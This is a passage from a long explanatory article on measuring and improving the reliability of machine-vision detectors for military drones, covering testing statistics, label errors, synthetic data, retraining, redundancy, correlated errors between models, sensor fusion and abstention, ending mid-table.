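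Testing each situation separately makes the claim less dependent on the profile. If the miss rate is below 0.1% in every situation, the average is below 0.1% however often each one occurs. But testing 20 situations would take about 60,000 failure-free trials (20 × 2,995), and about twice as many for 95% confidence in all 20 results at once. The claim would still not cover situations missing from the list.

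### Dividing the images into cells

Researchers at the University of Liverpool, Heriot-Watt University and Dstl, among others, have developed a way to combine the operational profile with evidence about a network's robustness to small changes in an image. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates the probability that a network misclassifies the next random input. An earlier version, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues), gave three objections to ordinary test accuracy: the test set rarely matches the operational profile, it covers a tiny fraction of all possible images, and it gives no evidence about robustness to small changes. The first and third objections are serious, but the second is weaker than it sounds, because the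 3/p rule does not depend on how many images exist.

The method has four steps. The researchers first divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. They make each cell smaller than the distance that separates examples with different correct labels, so that everything in a cell should have the same label. In the second step they estimate how likely the next input is to fall in each cell, using the density of existing data. The third step is to generate random inputs within each cell and count how often the network gets them wrong. Finally, they add up the results:

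λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ

Here λ is the overall probability of misclassification, Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network misclassifies. The method also uses the uncertainty in the estimates to calculate an upper limit on λ.

Dong and colleagues first tried the method on three artificial problems, in which a network sorts points on a square into classes. The main example had 62,500 cells.

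| Dataset | Ordinary test error | Error averaged equally over cells | Error weighted by expected use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse training data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense training data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the main example, weighting corrected the estimate upward from what a plain average would give, because inputs were most common near the boundary between classes, where the network made most of its mistakes.

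Less reassuringly, the estimate for the sparse dataset is about a tenth of the ordinary test error. The researchers attribute such gaps to the robustness of these networks. Another likely cause is that they label cells containing no data by taking the network's own majority answer as correct, so a network that is consistently wrong throughout an empty cell gets a perfect score there. The upper limits, at 97.5% confidence, were no more than 0.003 percentage points above the estimates, but they do not account for the possibility that the majority answer is wrong.

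Photographs have far too many dimensions to divide into a full set of cells. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the count of numbers. The researchers therefore use a second network to compress each picture into eight or 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and test a random sample of cells around existing pictures. On small photographs from CIFAR-10, testing one cell took 6.74 seconds, so 10,000 cells would take about 19 hours.

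They applied this version to a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and an oil barrel, and to a real ground robot that had to recognise five kinds of sign. Adversarial training lowered the underwater vehicle's estimated misclassification rate, but it cut the ground robot's mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. The assessment showed that such a loss could outweigh the gain in robustness.

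Dong and colleagues say it is still hard to learn the operational profile from sparse data, find the correct label for every cell, know how images vary within a cell, and test enough cells on a limited budget. They say these problems are easier for driverless cars, which have millions of miles of recorded driving. Their method covers only classification, not location, timing or tracking, and for simplicity they removed pictures that contained several labelled objects from the underwater data. Applying the method to a drone that must find one tank among trucks and wrecks would take considerable further work.

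### Wrong labels and convenient metrics

A test cannot show that a detector is 99.9% reliable if 1% of the test's labels are wrong. A perfect detector would score 99%, and a detector that had learned to copy the labellers' mistakes would score higher. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong in the test sets of ten widely used datasets, and at least 6% in the ImageNet validation set.

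In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed every mistake that a few leading models made on a version of ImageNet that accepts more than one correct label. Nearly half were not mistakes, so the models' true error rate was little more than half the measured one. But checking only the apparent mistakes will mostly raise the score, because it misses images where the model's answer matches a wrong label.

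Military testers can avoid most labelling errors on a range, where they know which vehicles they parked there. Satellite imagery of a foreign army is much harder to label. If the soldiers who correctly identified tanks 84% of the time had labelled a test set alone, a perfect detector would have scored only 84% on those tanks. Labels for a test of 99.9% reliability should have an error rate well below one in 1,000, which would probably require several experts and information from other sources.

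A supplier can also get a good score by choosing what to measure. Janssens and Middeldorp (2026), in *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, describe two hypothetical purchases of radar software for detecting small drones. In one, a start-up trains and tests its network only on fixed-wing drones, and the buyer learns this when a drone with rotors attacks. In the other, a military buyer demands 85% accuracy. The manufacturer uses data from clear, dry weather, and an employee manipulates the data to reach the threshold. The radar then fails in a hailstorm.

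Both cases are hypothetical, so they show how a purchase could go wrong but not how often it does. Janssens and Middeldorp recommend that suppliers register their research design in advance, including the data they will use and later updates. This would make it harder to change the test after seeing the results. A buyer would still have to notice that the registered plan did not include hail. An independent test would provide stronger evidence than the supplier's own.

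The choice of metric matters even when everyone is honest. Two detectors that each make 20 errors in 1,000 decisions have the same accuracy, even if one missed 20 launchers and the other mistook 20 buses for launchers. *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models* (Werner, Schumeg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Army, proposes a safety score that weights correct detections, correct rejections, misses and false alarms by their consequences. It suggests taking the weights from existing military criteria for hazards and failures, which would leave less to individual opinion. The buyer should still fix the weights before the test, because a different choice could reverse the ranking of two detectors.

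### Ways to need fewer trials

Simulation is the most attractive way to reduce the number of live trials, because a computer can simulate thousands of encounters overnight. Butler and Finelli's flight computer received ten inputs a second. If a system instead received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could expect its first failure after 16 days rather than about a million years. But Butler and Finelli warned that slow systems usually take longer to run and that someone also has to check whether each answer is right.

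The larger assumption is that a model fails as often in the simulator as in the real world. Dong and colleagues say that simulation needs good reason to think the simulator is realistic, high coverage of possible scenarios and some real-world testing. To check directly that a simulator reproduces a failure rate of one in 1,000, testers would need the thousands of real trials they hoped to avoid.

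Pairing simulated and real trials can still save some work. If testers recreate every real trial in the simulator and also run many additional simulations, the number of real trials needed for a given precision falls to roughly 1 − r² of the original number, where r is the correlation between simulated and real outcomes. With a correlation of 0.9, they would need about a fifth as many real trials, though a correlation that high would be hard to achieve for rare failures.

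Testers can also search for failures deliberately. Werner and colleagues describe software that searched for inputs that would make a neural network drive unsafely behind another car in a simulator. One search found inputs that made the network turn wrongly, but none of them could occur in the simulation. Two other searches found manoeuvres by the leading car that made the network crash into it or leave the road. Such results help engineers repair a model, but they don't give a failure rate, because the search selects bad cases. A search that finds no failures may simply have missed them.

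Some sampling methods can estimate a failure rate from difficult cases. Dong and colleagues use one that splits a rare event into stages. For a one-in-a-million failure, the program estimates the probabilities of six successive steps towards it, each about one in ten, and multiplies them. At 1,000 runs per step, this takes about 6,000 runs, whereas plain random sampling would need about a million to produce one failure. The method requires a measure of how close each run came to failing. A program can calculate this for small changes to an image, but it is much harder to define for a new kind of camouflage.

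Bayesian statistics lets a tester count evidence from before the test. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, prior belief works like extra hours of failure-free running. If earlier evidence counted as 2,000 successful trials, a tester would need only about 1,000 more to claim 99.9% reliability. The 2,000 is hard to justify, though. Trials of an older version or in a different country deserve some weight, but there is no agreed way to decide how much.

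A supplier's good record provides only limited assurance about its next product. If ten earlier products from the same process all met their target and the tester has no other information, the chance that the next one will meet it is 11/12, or about 92%. Littlewood and Strigini found that even a good record combined with a long failure-free test does not greatly increase confidence. A tester who can run a system for only 1,000 hours, but wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, must have nearly that much confidence in it before the test begins.

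Formal verification replaces trials with a mathematical proof, for example that small changes to an image cannot alter the network's output. Dong and colleagues say the main obstacles are the size of the network and the number of inputs, and that the regions such proofs cover are usually smaller than the cells in their own method. The proof also needs an exact statement of what the system should do, and nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a tank. Littlewood and Strigini raised the more general problem that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones.

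*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure that mismatch. The researchers record a system's runs, build a simplified model that allows for uncertainty in its vision, and calculate the lowest chance that it will complete its task safely. They then use data from a new environment to estimate the probability that the model still applies there. The result might be 90% confidence that the system is at least 99% safe, and the confidence falls when the surroundings change. This makes the guarantee less misleading than one that assumes familiar conditions without saying so. So far the researchers have applied the method to an artificial route-following task and to mountain car, a standard exercise in which a program estimates a car's position from pictures and chooses between pushing left, pushing right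 and doing nothing.

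## How can the vision model itself be made more reliable?

Developers usually lower a model's failure rate by repeating a cycle. They record failures in use, group them by cause, collect or make similar images, label these, retrain the network, check that the new version hasn't become worse at anything, and send it back to the field. The Maven team did this in 2022, after its software failed in Ukrainian snow. Retraining helped, but in February 2024 Manson reported that the software's accuracy in snow was only 30%.

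### Recording the failures

A missed object is easiest to find later if the detector almost detected it. The software can save every detection box with a confidence above, say, 0.1 while displaying only those above 0.5. If a drone films a tank in snow and the detector gives it a confidence of 0.4, the tank is not displayed, but an engineer can find it later among the saved boxes. Sandireddy's fire detectors, however, sometimes produced no box at any useful confidence. To find such misses, people have to review randomly chosen images or compare the detector's output with another sensor's.

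Finding a detector's misses by reviewing random images takes longer as the detector improves. If one image in 100 shows a tank and the detector misses 1% of tanks, a reviewer will look through an average of 10,000 images to find each miss. At a miss rate of 0.1%, the average rises to 100,000.

The images also have to reach the developers. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's founders had access to several years of drone video, but it was sitting in cupboards and they could not integrate it with current systems. They had to persuade different military groups to let them collect new footage, for example from helicopters. Footage from attack drones is even harder to get, because a drone that explodes destroys its recording, and one that has lost its radio link cannot send back the last seconds of video.

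### Grouping them by cause

When a model misses vehicles, developers need to work out what the missed cases have in common before they can make good use of them. If the cause is snow, the model needs winter training images, but these will not help much if the cause is a blurred camera.

People normally do this sorting by hand. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models, which learn to relate pictures to text, could do some of it. One such model turns each test picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures with similar content get similar lists. Subtracting the average list for the type of object pictured should leave mostly information about the surroundings. An algorithm then groups similar lists, and a second model, GPT-5 mini, receives ten pictures from each group and describes what they share in at most five words. Developers can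 then compare how accurate their classifier is on each group.

The researchers first tried the method on 887 photographs of dogs, with a classifier that named the breed correctly 90% of the time. The method found nine groups, such as dogs in snow and dogs lying on furniture, and left 53% of the photographs ungrouped. Accuracy was 94% for dogs in snow but 71% for a group of blurred or low-resolution pictures. That difference could easily be chance, because the blurred group had only 14 photographs and the classifier made four mistakes where one or two would be normal. The method did better when the researchers added artificial snow, rain, blur or black bars to the photographs. The classifier's accuracy fell to 38%, and the method sorted the pictures largely by type of damage, even when the damage was light.

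The results for military vehicles were less useful. The researchers used 289 pictures of vehicles from three videos of Ukraine, and the groups mostly reflected which video the pictures came from, which a developer could have learned from the file names. In one group of 57 pictures, nearly all from a low-quality video, the classifier was right only 44% of the time. GPT-5 mini described this group as "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting" and did not mention the poor quality. When the researchers combined three military collections, most of the 22 groups contained pictures from only one collection. They suspect that the models' training data included too few military vehicles and that the surroundings varied too little. They conclude that the method cannot yet fully automate model checking, but could help analysts decide where to look.

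The classifier scored 79%, 100% and 100% on the three groups whose descriptions mentioned snow. In these few videos, poor image quality was a much bigger problem than snow, so a team that had ordered winter pictures would not have fixed the main problem.

Developers can test a suspected cause of failure by changing one thing at a time. Using a 3D model, they can produce two pictures of the same tank from the same angle, one with snow and one without, and compare the detector's output. The reliability of the result depends on how closely the simulated snow resembles real snow. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews this use of artificial images and notes that researchers have explored it far less than training on such images.

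### Collecting or making similar images

If snow is the cause, the developers need more pictures of tanks in snow, and the most direct way to get them is to film some. For a European project called STORE, researchers filmed Soviet-designed tanks and other vehicles at a military site in France and a snowy test site in Norway. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 3,316 frames from these videos. They recommend investing in more such collections, with more varied places and objects, since two sites cannot represent every battlefield.

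Developers can also make artificial training pictures. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to tell apart 15 types of military vehicle, with either eight or 24 real photographs of each. They made 150 more pictures of each type by rendering 3D models in varied scenes, and another 150 with FLUX, an image generator that they had adapted to each type using the same real photographs. In one version, they also gave FLUX an outline from the 3D model to control the vehicle's pose.

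The table gives the detector's mean average precision on 449 real photographs, in per cent, with a box overlap of at least 0.5.

| Training pictures | 8 real photographs per vehicle | 24 real photographs per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and rendered | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, rendered, and generated from outlines | 82.7 | 89.3 |

Rendered pictures alone gave a score of only 26.6. Real photographs also raised the score far more per picture. Adding 16 real photographs to a starting set of eight per vehicle raised it by about 20 points, and so did adding 300 artificial pictures. An army that can take those 16 photographs should do so. Artificial pictures are most useful for vehicles it cannot photograph or weather it cannot wait for.

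Rendered pictures are a poor substitute for real ones partly because they tend to have less fine texture. A network may also learn to rely on quirks of the rendering program that no real camera produces. According to Hofmeijer and colleagues, a few real pictures may correct such shortcuts, although nobody has fully explained why so few help so much. Several studies they review found that adding variety to artificial pictures helped more than making them realistic. For the tank, this would mean rendering it in many depths of snow, from many angles and in many kinds of light, even if none of the scenes looked real.

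Generated pictures also add limited information. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes a comparison by Geng and colleagues in which classifiers trained on real pictures from a generator's training data consistently outperformed classifiers trained on the generator's own pictures. The gains for military vehicles also come from an easy test, in which most of the 449 photographs were close-up views, so they are weak evidence about a tank that fills five pixels.

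### Labelling them

Somebody has to draw a box around every tank in the new training pictures. If a labeller overlooks a snow-covered tank, training treats it as background, and the network learns to miss the very tanks the developers want it to detect. Rendered pictures avoid this problem because the rendering program records where it places each vehicle.

Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the US armed services. Manson told The Wire China that their work wasn't good or consistent enough, and that some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then tried a series of companies, with varying success, and she says that labelling problems continue.

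The US government has since decided to spend heavily on labels. In September 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) awarded a contract called Sequoia to Enabled Intelligence, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). The contract, which NGA calls its largest labelling effort to date, will support Maven, among other programmes. It is worth up to $708 million over as long as seven years, though actual spending may be much lower. If each carefully checked image cost $5, the full amount would buy about 140 million of them. That is a huge collection, but in the earlier illustration of how much data each extra nine requires, a detector needed 100 million images to reach 99.9% even on the more favourable assumption.

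### Retraining from a better starting point

Most developers now start from a large pretrained model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own pictures. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps when military pictures are scarce. They tested CLIP-style models on 18 types of military vehicle, with 16 training photographs of each. To simulate snow, they covered between 0% and 100% of each test picture with small grey dots.

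The researchers report robustness to snow as a fraction of each model's accuracy on clear pictures. Multiplying the two gives the model's approximate average accuracy over all the levels of snow:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on clear pictures | Average accuracy in simulated snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPA, not fine-tuned | 304 million | 55.6% | 30% |
| CLIPA, only the final layer trained | 304 million | 84.0% | 30% |
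| CLIPA, all layers fine-tuned | 304 million | 93.3% | 42% |
| Perception Encoder, not fine-tuned | 320 million | 81.0% | 49% |
| Large Perception Encoder, not fine-tuned | 1.88 billion | 88.5% | 63% |

Fine-tuning all the layers on fewer than 300 photographs greatly improved results on clear pictures, but helped much less in simulated snow, where grey dots covered part of the picture. Training only the final layer did not help in snow on average, and when dots covered 30% of the picture it lowered the model's score from 49.1% to 43.1%. A developer who tested only on clear pictures would have missed this. The Perception Encoder, which had better pretraining than CLIPA, was more accurate in simulated snow without any military training pictures. For the tank in snow, choosing a better pretrained model may therefore help more than fine-tuning. The researchers ran each test once, and grey dots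 are a crude imitation of a white vehicle on white ground. They recommend adding realistic obstructions to the training pictures, but did not test this.

Pretrained detectors are still poor at military work without training on military images. Liezenga and colleagues tried eight families of detector on the STORE videos, which are private, so none of the models could have seen them before. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, without naming the type, and the best reached an average precision of 29.3%. A little of the shortfall is unimportant, because occasionally a detector scored poorly only for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside its box. But under a stricter measure, no detector scored above 10% on small objects seen from the air, which is a drone's usual view.

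### Learning from images that stay secret

Another country may already have the winter pictures but be unable to share them. Federated learning is a way to train on such pictures without moving them. A coordinator sends every site a copy of the same model. Each site trains its copy on its own images and returns only the new weights. The coordinator then averages them:

θ = Σ (nₖ/n) θₖ

where θₖ stands for the weights from site k, nₖ is the number of images at that site and n is the total. It sends the averaged model back to the sites, and they repeat the process many times.

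In the doctoral dissertation *War Machine Learning* (University of Turku), Vasankari (2026) argues that data is the main constraint on military AI and proposes federated learning as a secure way to develop military models together. The proposal is sensible, but the dissertation's publication on federated learning surveys methods and does not test them on images from several armies. By the earlier calculation, even perfect pooling of data among ten organisations would cut each one's errors only by a factor of two or three.

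A real federation would probably gain less. If the site with the snow pictures held 2% of the images, its weights would count for only 2% of the average. Sites may also follow different labelling rules, for example on whether a burnt-out wreck is still a tank. The weights a site returns can reveal something about the images it trained on, and a compromised site could send back poisoned weights. Federation also doesn't fix poor sensor data. Vasankari also worked on a sonar model that failed for that reason, and adding more sites with equally poor sonar would not have helped.

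### Checking that nothing got worse

After retraining, the network may find the tank in snow but miss something it used to find. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls this a negative flip, an example that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all test examples that are negative flips. According to *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), the obvious way to update a model, fine-tuning it again on the old and new data together, improves overall performance but produces many negative flips.

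An average can hide them completely. Suppose developers add winter pictures and compare two versions on 10,000 vehicles:

| Surroundings | Vehicles | Missed by old version | Missed by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare ground | 9,000 | 90 (1%) | 180 (2%) |
| Snow | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 100 (10%) |
| All | 10,000 | 490 (4.9%) | 280 (2.8%) |

The new version's overall miss rate is more than 40% lower than the old version's, but it misses twice as many vehicles on bare ground, so a unit that receives it in July will be worse off.

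Liezenga and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they fine-tuned detectors on VisDrone, a public collection of drone pictures of Chinese cities. The best detector's average precision rose from 18.7% to 25.8% on aerial views but fell from 29.7% to 21.9% on ground views. Its combined score fell only from 29.3% to 27.3%. All the aerial videos came from France and all the ground videos from Norway, so location may explain part of the difference.

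Developers can catch such losses with a regression test for each group. They keep a fixed set of pictures for each condition, such as snow, forest or wrecks, and never train on them. They run the old and new versions on every set and hold back the new version if it does clearly worse on an important group. The sets have to be fairly large. With 30 pictures in a group, a version that misses 5% of vehicles has a 21% chance of finding all of them, so developers could easily miss a serious loss. New failures are most likely to go unnoticed in the rarest groups, which also have the fewest pictures to spare for testing.

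### Fitting the model onto a drone

The new version may be too large for the computer that has to run it. At one byte per parameter, the largest Perception Encoder needs nearly two gigabytes for its weights alone. The smallest model in that family has 90 million parameters, but its average accuracy in simulated snow, calculated as before, was 33%, compared with 63% for the largest.

Developers compress models before putting them on small devices. They can prune a network by removing its less important weights, or quantise it by storing each weight with less precision. *A Comparative Study of CNN Optimization Methods for Edge AI* (2026) found that pruning shrank a large network to less than half its size and lowered its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. Two networks that were already small shrank much less and lost 4.1 and 9.0 points. Pruning makes a model faster only if the device can run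 pruned networks efficiently, according to *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026).

Compressing a model can reduce its accuracy on rare objects by more than the average suggests. In *CropCop* (2026), a model that recognises 120 classes of plant health lost only 0.05 points of overall accuracy after quantisation, but classes with fewer than 100 training pictures lost an average of 2.6 points on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Some classes had as few as seven test pictures, so this figure is uncertain. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical images, where accuracy generally fell earlier and further for rarer classes as pruning increased. However, in *Deep Learning-Driven Peptide Classification in Biological Nanopores* (2025), pruning affected all classes about equally. None of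 these tests used military images, but a model trained to recognise a rare missile launcher would also have few pictures of it to learn from.

A small model may also fail on different pictures from a large one. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) compared its smallest and largest models and found that both failed on only 35% of the pictures that at least one of them got wrong. The regression tests therefore have to use the compressed version, preferably on the drone's own computer. A cautious force would then run the new version silently alongside the old one for a few weeks and have people examine the cases where the two disagree.

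### How close do these measures come to a nine?

Adding a nine to a model's reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires a tenfold cut in failures. The next table shows how much the main measures reduced the gap between a model's score and 100%. The first three rows use average precision, which is not a failure rate, so the factors are only a rough guide.

| Measure | Gap before | Gap after | Reduced by a factor of |
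|---|---|---|---|
| 24 real photographs per vehicle instead of 8 | 37.1 | 16.9 | 2.2 |
| Artificial pictures added to 8 real ones | 37.1 | 17.3 | 2.1 |
| Artificial pictures added to 24 real ones | 16.9 | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Better pretraining at a similar model size | 44.4 | 19.0 | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuning all layers, clear pictures | 44.4 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Fine-tuning all layers, simulated snow | 70 | 58 | 1.2 |

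None of these methods achieved a tenfold improvement. Fine-tuning on clear pictures came closest, but largely because the model was so poor at naming military vehicles at first. The benefits of better labels and federated learning are harder to quantify, because the public evidence for them is mainly a contract and a proposal.

Combining measures helps, but by less than the product of their separate effects. Tripling the real photographs and adding artificial ones together reduced the gap by a factor of 3.5. If the two had worked independently, the factor would have been 4.7, but presumably both fixed some of the same failures. All of these models also started below 90% accuracy, where errors are easier to fix, so a developer whose model is already right 99% of the time should expect smaller gains from the same work.

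## Can a system be more reliable than the vision model inside it?

Better training seldom cuts a vision model's failures tenfold, but a system can fail less often than its parts. A twin-engined airliner that loses one engine can still land on the other, so it crashes far less often than its engines fail. Engineers can similarly add a second detector or sensor to a vision system, let the software decline doubtful cases, give the system something safe to do when vision fails, or use it only where it works well. How much these measures help depends largely on whether they fail at the same moments as the model.

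### Two detectors that miss the same tanks

Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of tanks, and the system reports a tank if either detector finds it. The system then misses only the tanks that both detectors miss. If the misses are independent, that is 1% of 1%, or 0.01% of tanks, so combining the detectors raises the detection rate from 99% (two nines) to 99.99% (four nines).

Real detectors tend to miss the same tanks. Let p be each detector's miss rate. The correlation ρ between their misses measures how much more often they miss together than independent detectors would, on a scale where 1 means that they always miss together:

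ρ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Rearranging gives the joint miss rate:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 1% and ρ = 0.3, the two terms are 0.01% and 0.297%, so the pair misses about 0.31% of tanks, about 31 times as many as it would if the misses were independent.

| Correlation | Tanks that both miss | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 4.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 3.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 3.0 |
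| 0.3 | 0.31% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.60% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.00% | 2.0 |

When p is small, the second term dominates and the pair's miss rate is about ρp. With a correlation of 0.3, the second detector therefore misses about 30% of what the first one misses, however good the two detectors are. To reduce a miss rate of 1% to 0.1%, the correlation must be about 0.09 or lower.

Reporting whatever either detector finds also passes on the false alarms of both. In tests on software that detects AI-generated images, *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found that an "any detector fires" rule was right only 72% of the time because one detector raised 396 false alarms. That was 22.9 percentage points below a combination that had learned how to weigh the detectors.

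The opposite rule, which requires both detectors to agree, suits a search for rare targets. In the earlier example of 10 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, one detector that missed 1% of launchers and wrongly flagged 1% of other vehicles raised about 100 false alarms and had a precision of 9%. If two such detectors had to agree and their errors were independent, about one false alarm would remain and the precision would be 91%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, about 31 false alarms would remain and the precision would be 24%. In both cases the pair would still find about 9.8 of the 10 launchers.

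### Independent programmers, shared mistakes

Software engineers once hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data and determined whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more.

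Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

The shared mistakes tended to come from hard parts of the problem. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Supporters of multi-version programming disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of describing it inaccurately.

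Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and reached a similar result. They gave the original specification to agents from several companies and tested the 48 programs that passed the screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many contained the same geometrical mistake, even when they were written in different programming languages.

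When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three and took the majority answer, the average number of failures still fell from 387 to 131 per million, a gain of about half a nine in reliability. Most of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of the failures. Voting did very little about the mistake that many programs shared. At the 95th percentile, single programs failed 429 times and groups of three failed 419 times.

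Redundancy doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that redundant components fail independently at very high levels of reliability. To show that a pair of detectors misses fewer than one tank in 10,000, a buyer still needs about 30,000 encounters without a joint miss, the same number as for a single detector.

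### How often vision models err together

Besides working to the same specification, developers of vision models often train them on the same public pictures or start from the same pretrained network.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran up to five detectors on images from a driving simulator and counted the errors, both misses and false alarms, that all of them made on the same object. One detector was wrong on 19.4% of objects. With a second detector of a different design, both were wrong on 9.6%, and with five designs, all five were wrong on 4.4%. If the detectors had made errors independently, each at the first one's rate, two would have shared errors on 3.8% of objects and five on about 0.03%.

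In Nagao and Machida's tests, pairing two detectors gave less protection against errors when their designs were similar. Two detectors from the YOLO family, a popular line of fast detectors, were both wrong on 15.6% of objects. Pairing one of them with FCOS, which works differently, reduced this to 7.8%.

These figures include only the errors that no vote could correct, so a working system does worse. If one detector reports a pedestrian and another doesn't, the software can't tell which is right. Majority voting among four detectors reached a mean average precision of 60.9%, only slightly above the best single detector's 58.8%. Adding a fifth, weaker detector lowered it to 55.9%.

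Voting helped even less with models that answer questions about photographs. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 vision-language models and found an average correlation of 0.67 between models from the same family and 0.53 between models from different families. By one measure, the 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters. On one test, a weighted vote scored 86.7% and the best single model scored 86.3%. Always picking the best of the models' answers would have scored 95.1%.

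If a correlation of 0.53 also held for two detectors that each miss 1% of tanks, the pair would miss 0.53%. The correlation might be higher for detectors that accurate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models had more strongly correlated errors.

There is some evidence that different models make different mistakes. *FailBench* (2026) tested 13 models that judge whether a robot has completed its task. In an average pair, both models were wrong on only 28% of the cases that at least one got wrong. Even so, combining the three best models raised the score only from 0.76 to 0.78.

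Sometimes the image doesn't contain the answer. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten very different models to name the land cover in each pixel of an overhead image with 204 colour bands. All ten were wrong on the same 1,156 pixels, out of about 39,000. In one run, 83% of the wrong answers on such pixels came from confusing the same two classes. This is the Bayes error again, and an eleventh model would be unlikely to remove it, though a different kind of measurement might.

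### Adding a different sensor

An ordinary camera records reflected light, a thermal camera records heat, and a radar records echoes of its own radio waves. A tank under a tree at night may be obvious in a thermal image even if an ordinary camera can't pick it up. In an early measurement from 2015, Hwang, Park and colleagues reported that adding thermal images reduced a pedestrian detector's average miss rate by 15%. That is a useful gain, but adding a nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires a 90% reduction in failures.

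Combining different types of sensors also makes deception harder. A wooden replica of a rocket launcher has no warm engine, so a thermal camera may expose it even if it fools an ordinary camera. The enemy can respond by putting a heater inside the replica.

Spray can defeat the single-camera drone boats that Manson described to The Wire China, and a second lens would help less than it might seem because rough seas affect both lenses at once. Suppose the sea is calm 90% of the time, when spray blocks each lens 1% of the time, and rough the other 10%, when spray blocks each lens 40% of the time. Overall, spray blocks each lens 4.9% of the time. If the blockages were independent overall, spray would block both lenses 0.24% of the time. If they were independent only within each sea condition, it would block both about 1.6% of the time.

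In fact, spray would block both lenses about 1.6% of the time, nearly always in rough seas. Although the drops hit each lens independently in any given sea, the correlation is 0.29 because rough seas make both lenses more likely to be blocked, just as certain inputs were hard for most of the programmers. A third lens would reduce the time when all are blocked to about 0.6%. Radar is a stronger addition because spray on a camera lens doesn't affect it, though radar echoes from large waves can hide a vessel.

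Adding more cameras helps less than adding a different type of sensor. In the driving simulator, Nagao and Machida fed one detector images from five cameras mounted up to 60 centimetres either side of the centre. The detector got 9.7% of objects wrong in all five views, about the same share as two different detectors both got wrong with one camera. Voting on the five views lowered average precision, partly because objects appeared in slightly different places in each view. The simulator did not include spray, the condition in which several lenses should help most.

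Engineers also have to choose whether to give each sensor its own detector and merge the finished reports, or to merge the data inside a single network. Merging inside the network works very well in clear weather, but *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) warns that one corrupted sensor then compromises the features all the sensors share, and that developers often have to retrain the whole network. According to *SAMFusion* (2025), researchers typically test the robustness of such methods only on good-weather data. *RAF* (2026) reviews earlier combinations of camera, radar and lidar and finds none that deals with weather covering part of a camera's view, which is the drone boat's problem.

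Even very different sensors can fail from the same cause, such as a faulty power supply or a mounting that shakes loose. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

### Declining doubtful cases

A classifier can also become more reliable by answering fewer questions. Engineers call this abstention. Suppose that a model names 900 of 1,000 vehicles correctly and that its errors are concentrated among its least confident answers:

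| Share of vehicles answered | Errors | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 10% |
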